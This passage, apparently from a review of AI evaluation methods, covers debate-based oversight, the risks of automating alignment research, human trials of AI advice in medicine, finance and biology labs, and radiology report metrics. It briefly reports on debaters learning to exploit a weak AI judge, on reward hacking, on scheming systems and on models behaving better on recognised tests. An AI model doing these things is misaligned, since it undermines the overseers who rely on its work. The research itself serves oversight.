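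In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for a mistake. A single critique produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing.

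Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the successful and unsuccessful pairings. In the successful ones, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those it reached with one. Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pairing, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

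In the successful pairings, the judge's final macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer could have used the critic's verdicts directly and got labels of about the same quality. The judge becomes useful when the critic might be dishonest, but the experiment didn't test that because nobody had trained these critics to mislead.

It also didn't train any model on the labels. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that did use debate in training. Wells and colleagues found that debate with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. Debate may therefore reduce training's tendency to make errors harder to spot, but it doesn't eliminate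 it.

### New evidence or only new arguments

The results also conflict because some debates give the judge new evidence and others don't. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate helped in several earlier experiments where the debaters could quote from a story the judge couldn't see. Its advantage shrank when the judge had the story too.

This fits the data-processing inequality. A quotation from a hidden document is new data, which could help any judge, but an argument about a program the judge can already read helps only if it makes up for the judge's weaknesses. The debaters in the COVID-19 study could quote scientific sources, which may be one reason their judges benefited. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, judges could see both the problem and the answer, and the benefit depended on the pairing.

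An oversight experiment should report what the judge can see and how often the overseen system is right. It should also include two baselines: an unaided judge and always accepting the system's answer. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether an improvement came from new evidence, better use of the existing evidence, or a comparison with an unusually poor adviser.

### When nobody knows the right answer

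All of these experiments rely on known answers. The main objection to using them in alignment is that the most important decisions have no known answers. If no person can tell whether an advanced system's answer is right, an experimenter can't score anyone's verdict on it.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a plan where AI systems do more and more of the research on making their successors safe. The plan would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Researchers can't safely check this estimate directly, by deploying the system where it could do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much it reveals about the real danger.

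The problem is milder in breast screening, because researchers can eventually count the interval cancers. In alignment, researchers might discover the equivalent failures only after a dangerous system was already in use.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written safety research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training on people's approval leaves the errors that people overlook, and AI systems make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. Errors may also be correlated across many pieces of research. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the next system is scheming, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on one assumption that still has a 10% chance of being false, and are uninformative if it is, the probability is about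 5%. An assessment that treated the papers as independent would then be far too optimistic, even if every paper were sound by its own standards.

The usual reply is to test oversight on similar tasks whose answers the experimenter knows, and Bowkis and colleagues recommend this themselves. One option is a task that only experts can judge, as in sandwiching. Another is a research problem solved after the model's training data ends, so the model can't have memorised the result. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI assistance. This resembles the use of simulated lesions in imaging research.

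These substitutes have limits. Somebody had to think of the hidden errors, so finding them is weak evidence that unfamiliar mistakes would be found too. Problems that people have solved may also differ from those they haven't. A model that follows its grader might behave better on a test it recognises than in real work. Most fundamentally, performance on the substitute matters only if it carries over to the real task, and researchers can't measure that directly without the missing answers. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about training AI systems on easier tasks in the hope that they will do well on harder ones.

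A method's failure on substitute questions, whose answers are known, is still informative. If people with 20 minutes and internet access can't do better on contract law than by simply accepting GPT-4's answers, there is little reason to trust the same method with a question that no one can check. Success is weaker evidence, because the method might stop working on harder questions. The lack of ground truth is also no reason to prefer approval ratings or similarity scores, since nobody can check whether high ratings or scores go with correct answers on questions that lack it.

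Researchers can partly test how far a result extends by making the task harder in stages. They could measure judges against systems of increasing ability, predict the judges' accuracy against the next system, and check the prediction while experts still know the answers. In related work in 2025, Engels and colleagues measured four kinds of oversight game as the gap in ability between overseer and system grew. According to Elasky and colleagues, success rates fell in all four as the overseen system became stronger. Researchers could use a steady decline to estimate where a method stops being reliable, but not to predict a new kind of error that appears only in systems stronger than any they had tested.

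## Trials of people acting on AI advice

In the oversight experiments, people judged whether an answer was right. But most people who consult an AI system want to use the answer to do something, such as choose a treatment or decide whether to see a doctor. Researchers can test whether the AI helps them do so by giving only some people access to it, then scoring what each group decides or achieves.

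### Reports for nurses, doctors and investors

The program BT-45 turned about 45 minutes of readings from a baby in intensive care into a written summary. Its developers describe it in *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* (2009). In an earlier paper, *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, Reiter, Gatt and colleagues report how 35 nurses and doctors used the summaries to choose treatments.

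Medical experts selected 24 sets of readings and specified which of 18 possible actions were appropriate or inappropriate for each. Participants had three minutes to choose actions after seeing a graph, BT-45's summary or a summary by a human expert. Their score was the share of appropriate actions they chose minus the share of inappropriate ones. It averaged 0.39 with the human summaries, 0.34 with BT-45's and 0.33 with the graphs. The difference between BT-45 and the graphs was not significant.

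The researchers also measured how much the events mentioned by BT-45 and the human experts overlapped. The overlap was low, averaging 0.21 on a scale where 1 means identical, but greater overlap was not associated with a smaller gap in decision scores. The scores depended on whether the summary contained the facts needed for the decision. When staff should have adjusted the monitoring equipment, they scored 0.59 with the human summaries and 0.22 with BT-45's. BT-45 gave little weight to readings it had identified as sensor faults, because they had no medical importance, so it left out the evidence that the sensors needed attention. When the baby needed support for its blood pressure, staff did at least as well with BT-45's summaries (0.55) as with the human ones (0.45).

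Huang and colleagues tested market commentary by the trades it led to. They collected 30 days of professional broadcasts about the Taiwanese stock market, consisting of morning briefs and closing reports. GPT-4o wrote alternatives from the news, one version about the most active stocks and another about the companies the journalists had mentioned. Three people with two to seven years of investing experience and three AI models read the texts, with no other sources, and picked stocks to buy or sell. A purchase was correct if the price rose by more than 0.55% by the next close or opening of the market, and a sale was correct if it fell by more than 0.5%. The table gives the average share of correct trades:

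| Text | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Morning, journalists | 37% | 42% |
| Morning, GPT-4o on active stocks | 46% | 45% |
| Morning, GPT-4o on journalists' companies | 46% | 45% |
| Closing, journalists | 47% | 62% |
| Closing, GPT-4o on active stocks | 58% | 56% |
| Closing, GPT-4o on journalists' companies | 55% | 58% |

For the closing reports, people did worst with the journalists' text, while the AI models did best with it. A publisher who chose a text by testing it on AI models would therefore have chosen the one people did worst with. Huang and colleagues still recommend AI investors as standard evaluators because AI investors' decisions are reproducible.

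However, the human results are uncertain. Each person made about four trades per closing report, or roughly 110 in 30 days, so chance could easily shift one person's accuracy by 5 points. One investor was right 75% of the time with GPT-4o's closing reports on active stocks. The other two averaged 49% whether they used GPT-4o's reports or the journalists', so the first investor accounts for the whole difference between the two sets of reports. According to the abstract, teams of people and AI models beat either alone, but the paper gives no results for teams.

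Huang and colleagues did not compute BLEU, ROUGE or any other text metric, relying on earlier work for the claim that such metrics predict usefulness poorly. Their data still suggest a problem with scoring text by its similarity to a reference. The journalists' text would usually be the reference and so would get a perfect score, yet people's trades were least accurate with it, both in the morning and at the close.

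### Members of the public with a chatbot

A much larger experiment tested medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios. In one, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema with friends. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that led them to that choice.

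Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, which implies that a little under half of the control group's answers named a relevant condition.

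Help from a chatbot did not significantly affect participants' choice of action. About 43% of all participants' choices were right, compared with 56.3% for the models alone and 20% for random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

The transcripts make it possible to see where the correct information was lost:

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
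|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models scored about 26 percentage points lower in conversations with participants than when given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of the 16 gave more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

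The models made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, barely better than if they had chosen at random from the suggestions. They also listed fewer conditions than the models suggested, which gave them fewer chances to include a relevant one.

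That points to a weakness in the main measure, which counts an answer as a success if it contains any relevant condition, however many irrelevant ones it also includes. A model tested alone could therefore score well partly by giving a long list, but such a list is not much use to someone who can't tell which conditions apply. The comparison with the control group is still fair in this respect, because both groups had the same instructions.

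In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, one of the researchers, warns that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The experiment only partly supports this, because although the chatbots sometimes gave dangerous advice, their users chose the right action about as often as people who used other sources. The participants were also imagining the symptoms. A person in pain might describe them more fully, or be too frightened to read the reply carefully.

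The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. No one seems to have published a repeat with newer models. A newer model might recover some of the lost information by asking about missing symptoms, as a doctor would. It is harder to predict whether people would choose better among its suggestions. Testing a newer model on complete written cases can't settle either question, because whoever wrote the case has already decided which symptoms matter.

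### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether two tests that are easier to run would have revealed the problem. For one, they selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, and compared each model's score with the results of people using it. The models scored higher than their users in 56 of 60 comparisons, and their scores were largely unrelated to how well the users did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

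In the other test, a language model replaced each participant. This simulated patient received the scenario, asked one of the three chatbots for help and answered the same two questions. The researchers ran 300 conversations, ten for each combination of chatbot and scenario.

| | Simulated patients | People |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

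The simulation reproduced part of the loss. Its score of 60.7% was well below the 94.9% that the models achieved alone, so a developer who ran it would have learned that conversation makes the task harder. But the developer would have greatly overestimated how well people would do, and would have learned little about which scenarios they found difficult. For choosing an action, a scenario that was 10 points easier for simulated patients was only 2 to 3 points easier for people. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, so a moderate relationship is possible.

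The simulated patients were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. A capable language model simulating a patient can probably identify the important symptoms and the right suggestion, both of which people found hard.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The same method can measure the dangers of a model. AI companies want to know whether their models could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and they often rely on tests in which the model answers expert questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead measured what novices could do in a real laboratory.

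The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practical experience of the relevant techniques. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers chose these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

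| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for all three core tasks | 12% | 27% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the cell task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The forecasters were biology experts and people with a strong record in forecasting. They overestimated how many novices in each group would succeed, and expected AI to more than double the success rate.

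The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and participants with AI finished that task about six days sooner on average. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with AI requested materials sooner than people without it but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Heavier use of AI did not predict success on the cell task.

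Too few people finished to rule out an effect of AI. The data are compatible with AI making success a quarter as likely or 2.6 times as likely. Participants with AI got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

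The trial also had the wrong balance of errors for a safety decision. Like most significance tests in science, its test was set to rarely report an effect that doesn't exist, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. But Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had truly doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it, a miss rate of 64%. A company that fears missing a real danger more than raising a false alarm would want to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, or run a much larger trial. By a standard calculation, detecting a doubling of the odds 90% of the time would take about 430 people in each group.

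Hong and colleagues caution that their result is not an estimate of the worst case. They simplified some tasks, provided the laboratory and tested novices. A trained biologist might be better at spotting the models' mistakes, and newer models may make fewer. The trial is still better evidence of what novices could do with those models than benchmark scores, which had given no sign that so few would finish.

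### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Trials in working clinics can measure how AI advice affects patients. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training followed by an internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the patient's record to GPT-4o whenever the officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one comes with optional advice. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it before continuing.

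An earlier version of the tool gave advice only when officers clicked a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. In testing, the alerts went off too often over missing details of the patient's history, so Penda made them less sensitive.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. The absolute reductions were about 5.5 and 7 errors per 100 visits, so the officers without AI must have made diagnostic errors in roughly a third of visits and treatment errors in more than half.

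When GPT-4.1 graded the visits instead, the reductions were 19% and 22%. A study that relied on the AI grader would therefore have reported a considerably larger benefit for treatment than the doctors found. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o come from the same company and may share a bias towards the same kinds of note and treatment.

Doctors who review notes can judge only what an officer wrote down, so a tool that prompts officers to record more could reduce apparent errors without changing care as much. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and the difference was not significant.

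A later randomised trial at 16 of Penda's clinics measured patients' health as its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed the results for 9,347 patients. Experts reviewed what happened to each patient over 14 days and decided whether the treatment had failed.

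| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Correct antibiotic treatment, where assessed | 46% | 42% |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Median patient satisfaction (out of 5) | 4 | 4 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. However, expert reviewers rated the notes better with AI, and the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high.

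The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment matters because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics were sicker, the raw comparison would be misleading. The confidence interval for the adjusted result runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the result is consistent with either a useful benefit or a small harm.

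The expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. As with the chatbot users, much of the good advice went unused, with officers following the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports a favourable result in its title, but the improvement was in how clinicians documented diagnoses and plans. The trial found no clear improvement in the specific prescribing and diagnostic decisions it measured. It also did not establish a benefit to patients, which is a separate level in Fryback and Thornbury's framework.

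About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without AI, so the advice could prevent it for only a small minority. Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer who credits the tool with prompting her to find a baby's probable heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. The harm from missing such a defect might not appear for months.

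A benefit too small for the trial to confirm could still be worth having. The researchers' best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, and the AI cost about $0.04 per patient. If the estimate is right, preventing one failure would take 200 consultations and about $8 of computing, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the tool. Testing the estimate would require a larger trial.

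### Which comparison to make

These trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. Comparing people who have AI with the AI working alone often leads to a different conclusion. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. The results were similar for the radiologists reading chest X-rays.

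*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled such comparisons, using 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Combining the two helped when people alone were better than the AI and hurt when the AI alone was better.

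People can make better decisions with AI than alone and still do worse than the AI, so the average doesn't mean that giving people AI makes their decisions worse. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time alone and 70% with AI, while the AI alone is right 80% of the time. A clinic that must keep a human in charge should care mainly about the person's 10-point gain. The remaining 10 points are what its staff could still gain by using the advice well, or what the clinic gives up by not letting the AI decide. In Bean's trial, participants using the models did worse at naming conditions than both the models alone and people without them.

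The analysis also includes experiments older than any of the models in this section. As AI systems improve, they will do better alone on more decisions, so how people use their advice will matter more.

### What users' ratings measure

Asking users whether the AI helped is far easier than scoring their decisions. In Penda's first study, every officer with AI Consult who answered a survey said it had improved their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. The independent doctors also found fewer errors, so the officers were right that something had improved. But the survey answers did not indicate that the effect on patients would be too small for a trial of more than 9,000 people to detect.

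Hong and colleagues asked participants with AI how useful it was, and those without it how useful it would have been. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped them, though they could only imagine its effect.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* deliberately varied what participants expected of an AI model. Each of the 162 participants used one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Before they started, a web page told them which model they had and how capable it was. The description was accurate for a third of them, described a better model for another third, and described a worse one for the rest. Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a job, and invent funny phrases from sets of initials.

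Before using the models, people who believed they had a better one rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, while those who believed they had a worse one rated it at 4.8. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. The description of the model made no difference to the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people actually had.

The researchers then looked for what predicted the change in each person's opinion. Whether the model had met the person's expectations predicted it, as did the change in the person's own confidence, but how well the person had done on the tasks did not. The connection with expectations is partly built in, because people who have just said a model disappointed them are likely to give it a lower rating. The lack of a connection with performance is more informative, although GPT-5 scored the work and two of the three tasks had no single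 correct result.

This is a problem for public rankings based on users' votes if voters know which model they are rating. Hiding the model's name would remove that influence, but it would not help voters who can't tell whether an answer is right. In Bean's experiment, people could hardly tell a model's relevant suggestions from its irrelevant ones.

### Why such trials are rare

Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who worked on BT-45, looked for studies that measured how a language system in use changed something its users cared about, such as sales, errors or time. *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* (Reiter, 2026) reports his search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, which then held 105,850 papers. He searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "A/B test" and "deployed" and found 537 papers, of which 41 reported such measurements. He found four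 more by searching one conference's industry papers by hand.

Those 45 papers are 0.04% of the archive. The keyword search missed four of the ten relevant papers found by hand, so Reiter's best estimate of the true share is 0.1%, with a likely range of 0.05% to 0.2%. Only 14 of the 45 gave the measurement at least half a page and a table or figure. The rest typically described an automatic score at length and then mentioned the effect on users in a few sentences.

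The survey leaves out medical journals, which published both the chatbot experiment and the Kenyan trial. It also excludes tests like BT-45's, in which people made decisions about prepared cases. It therefore shows that researchers who build language systems seldom measure the systems' effects in use, but it doesn't show that such measurements are rare overall.

Of the 45 papers, 37 used A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of its product to randomly chosen users. In one, 88,106 visitors to a shopping site saw reviews translated either by a generic program or by one adapted to the site. The share of visitors who bought something was 8.7% higher with the adapted program. Such tests are cheap for a company that already has the users, but the company chooses what to measure. A rise in sales doesn't show whether buyers understood the reviews better or bought things that suited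 them.

Reiter helped run the only clinical trial in the survey. His team built a program that wrote personal letters encouraging people to stop smoking, and randomly assigned 2,553 smokers to receive a personal letter, a standard letter or a note of thanks. Six months later, the team asked who had stopped and checked the answers with saliva tests. The standard letter had the highest quit rate, although the difference was not significant. Readers might well have preferred the personal letters, and comparing the texts alone could not have shown that they didn't work.

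Reiter gives several reasons why researchers avoid such studies. They cost money, take a long time and usually need a partner who can put the system into use. Many researchers have never learned how to run one. Researchers in the field also tend to prefer comparing many systems on one shared set of test data, which is difficult when each system has different users.

The slowness of trials is a particular problem for AI, because by the time a trial ends, its results describe a system that few people still use. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial gained access to GPT-5 partway through, and the models in Bean's experiment were well over a year old when the results appeared in a journal. A developer can't wait that long to decide whether to release a model.

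Some of a trial's findings still apply after its figures are out of date. Patients will probably keep leaving out symptoms they don't know are important, and busy clinicians will probably keep dismissing alerts. A developer who knows this can design the next system to ask more questions or interrupt less often, then test whether the change helps. In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) cites Bean's experiment as a good example for the field, although he would prefer studies of real patients asking about their own illnesses.

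The time and money a trial takes depend heavily on what the researchers measure. Hong's participants spent a total of more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and nine people completed the core tasks. The Kenyan trial followed more than 9,000 patients, of whom fewer than 200 had a treatment failure. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in all, and collected the data in eight weeks. They needed far less time and money because every participant made a decision that the researchers could score immediately against the doctors' answers.

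An AI company could afford to repeat an experiment of that kind for each major model. The experiment would have revealed the failure, which did not show up in the exam questions and looked smaller in tests with simulated patients. It would not show whether patients recovered, and people may behave differently when the illness is their own. The company could then reserve longer trials with real patients for systems that passed the experiment.

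## Automatic scores for reports, code and reward models, checked against use

Even an eight-week experiment is too slow for a developer who has thirty versions of a model to compare this month, so developers rely on scores that a computer can calculate in minutes. To test whether such a score is useful, researchers calculate it for a set of systems, separately measure how well those systems perform, and check whether the two measures rank them in the same order.

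In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) gave two tests to models that interpret X-rays. The easier one to run was a set of 13,390 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis. The more realistic one was a set of 16 mock papers in the style of the exam that certifies British radiologists. On these papers, the model has to describe what it finds, and an AI judge marks the answer.

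| Model | Multiple choice | Mock exam (median, out of 125) |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 82.0% | 73.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | 79.3% | 18.0 |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5+ | 78.0% | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.6% | 44.0 |
| Harrison.Rad 1 | 75.3% | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.9% | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.9% | 23.0 |

Kendall's τ (tau) measures how well two rankings agree. These seven models form 21 pairs. In 14 of them, the model with the better multiple-choice score also did better in the exam, and in 7 it did worse, so τ is (14 − 7)/21, or 0.33. Identical rankings would give 1 and reversed rankings −1. Many studies instead report Pearson's r, which has the same range and measures how close the points on a graph of the two scores lie to a straight line.

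MedGemma-27B accounts for five of the seven disagreements, and without it τ would be 0.73. With so few systems, a single one can determine whether a score looks nearly useless or fairly good.

A high correlation means that the score would have been a good guide for choosing among the systems tested. The score may still fail on a new kind of system, as the contrast-to-noise ratio did with AI-reconstructed liver scans. A correlation also doesn't show that raising a system's score will improve the system. More capable models may write longer answers because they explain more, but padding an answer wouldn't improve it. The measure of performance may itself be a stand-in, like the AI judge's marks in the mock exam.

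### A right and a wrong report with similar scores

Several companies and universities are building models that draft radiology reports. Developers usually score a draft by comparing it with the report a radiologist wrote for the same image. Mall and colleagues describe a case where the radiologist reported consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) at the base of the right lung, fluid around that lung, and old rib fractures. One AI draft included all three findings but also reported fluid on the left. The other reported changes spread across both lungs, no fluid around them, and unremarkable bones. Judged clinically against the radiologist's report, only the first draft was acceptable.

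| Score | Acceptable draft | Unacceptable draft |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.855 | 0.843 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.199 | 0.187 |
| BLEU | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.184 | 0.017 |

RadGraph-F1 compares the findings and body parts that a program extracts from each report, and here it clearly separates the two drafts. But it can miss a correct answer that is worded differently. For an X-ray of a worn neck, "Cervical spondylosis" was an acceptable answer, but it scored zero on RadGraph-F1, ROUGE-L and BLEU and 0.819 on BERTScore. The answer "Cannot be determined from this image", given for a damaged shoulder, got the same four scores.

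Harrison.ai, the company behind the report, chose these examples, and the acceptable chest draft came from its own model. All four scores also ranked the better chest draft first. If a score were consistently higher for better drafts, even by a small margin, its average over thousands of reports could still rank the models correctly.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, found that the preference can go the other way. They used a language model to rewrite radiologists' reports, making 400 pairs that clinicians then checked. Half of the rewrites contained an error that could affect treatment, such as a 3 cm mass becoming 8 cm. The others contained a harmless change, such as "opacity behind the heart on the left side" for "left retrocardiac opacity". These are some of the average scores, out of 100:

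| Score | Serious errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 97 | 93 |
| BLEU | 78 | 42 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 81 | 59 |
| CheXbert | 88 | 90 |
| GREEN | 74 | 75 |

Seven of the nine scores tested were higher for the serious errors. The other two, CheXbert and GREEN, were lower for those errors, but only slightly. CheXbert compares 14 labels such as pneumonia and fracture, and GREEN uses a language model to look for errors.

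The researchers deliberately made the test hard. They kept the rest of the report around serious errors but often cut it around harmless changes, so the serious errors altered a smaller share of the text. The result shows that these scores follow the amount of rewording when it conflicts with the seriousness of the error. The test didn't measure how often the two conflict in drafts from real models.

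### Agreement with radiologists' error counts

Newer scores are meant to count clinical errors directly. GREEN uses a language model to list the matching findings in two reports and the clinically significant errors, then divides the number of matches by the number of matches plus errors. Researchers validate such scores by asking radiologists to count the errors in a set of drafts, then checking whether the score ranks the drafts in the same order.

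This is hard because radiologists often disagree. Li and colleagues examined ReXVal, a widely used set of drafts in which six radiologists counted six kinds of error. For serious errors, the average correlation between two radiologists' counts ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the kind of error and how the drafts had been chosen.

In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) built a similar set for CT. They had a language model write three drafts of the report for each of 100 scans, with up to seven deliberate errors. Two radiologists checked each draft without knowing where the errors were. The radiologists agreed fairly well on the total number of errors (τ = 0.69) but less well on the number that would change a patient's care (τ = 0.40). If ties are ignored, a τ of 0.40 means they put 70% of pairs of drafts in the same order.

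RadMatch, the researchers' own score, splits both reports into single findings, matches them up and grades each difference. Its count of serious errors agreed with the radiologists' at τ = 0.45, compared with 0.35 for CRIMSON, the next best score. Radiologists agree with each other no better than that, but their agreement is so low that it is an easy standard to meet. When three other radiologists audited RadMatch's decisions on 60 reports, they confirmed 94% of the errors it had counted, but they thought a quarter of those it had called serious were minor or not errors at all.

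Corbière and colleagues then used RadMatch to compare report-writing models with a fixed text that describes a normal scan, whatever the image shows. On one set of chest X-rays, the normal text had 2.53 serious errors per report and the best model had 2.08. On CT, 13 models produced 41 sets of results across four datasets, and 38 of those sets had significantly more serious errors than the normal text.

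The normal text is identical for every patient, so a doctor couldn't diagnose anyone from it. It does well because missed and invented findings count equally as errors, and the CT models invented more findings than they correctly reported. Plain accuracy has a similar weakness when lesions are rare. Corbière and colleagues chose the comparison because radiologists often start from such a template and edit it. A draft with more errors than the template would probably take longer to correct, but they didn't time anyone making corrections and say that a reader study is the next step.

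In some studies, people judge whether a draft is good enough to accept, which is closer to how drafts are used. In one study described by Mall and colleagues, 113 participants made 2,840 judgments of reports on 117 cases. They found drafts by Harrison.Rad 1 acceptable 65.4% of the time and radiologists' own reports acceptable 79.6% of the time. Without the radiologists' figure, an evaluator might have compared the model with a standard of 100% and thought it was much further behind than it was.

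None of these studies measured a treatment decision. A radiologist who calls an error serious is predicting that it would change what another doctor does. But that doctor might notice the error, order a second scan, or choose the same treatment anyway. In the Kenyan trial, better-rated notes came with no clear improvement in prescribing or recovery. A score that predicts radiologists' error counts can replace some of the work of counting errors. To learn whether it also predicts patients' treatment, researchers would have to give doctors reports with higher and lower scores and compare the doctors' treatment decisions.

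### How the reference report changes the ranking

Two radiologists can see the same things in an image, yet one lists every normal structure while the other writes "No acute abnormality". In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether these differences affect which model appears best. They had OpenAI's o3 rewrite reference reports in 12 ways, for instance by shortening the list of normal findings or adding headings. Radiologists compared 480 rewritten reports with the originals and found a difference that could affect treatment in only six. The researchers then scored nine models against the original and rewritten reports.

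On MIMIC-CXR, a large set of chest X-rays, a model called Libra scored significantly better than one called CheXOne against the original references. The score was RadCliQ-v1, the default on a public leaderboard. When the same AI drafts were scored against the rewritten references, CheXOne was significantly better in six of the 12 styles, the two tied in four, and Libra remained ahead in two.

This is partly because some models happen to write in the style of the reference. On another dataset, MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal" in 60% of its reports, while MedGemma-4B used it in fewer than 1% because it usually described the heart and the area around it separately. MedVersa did better and MedGemma-4B did worse when the references also combined the two.

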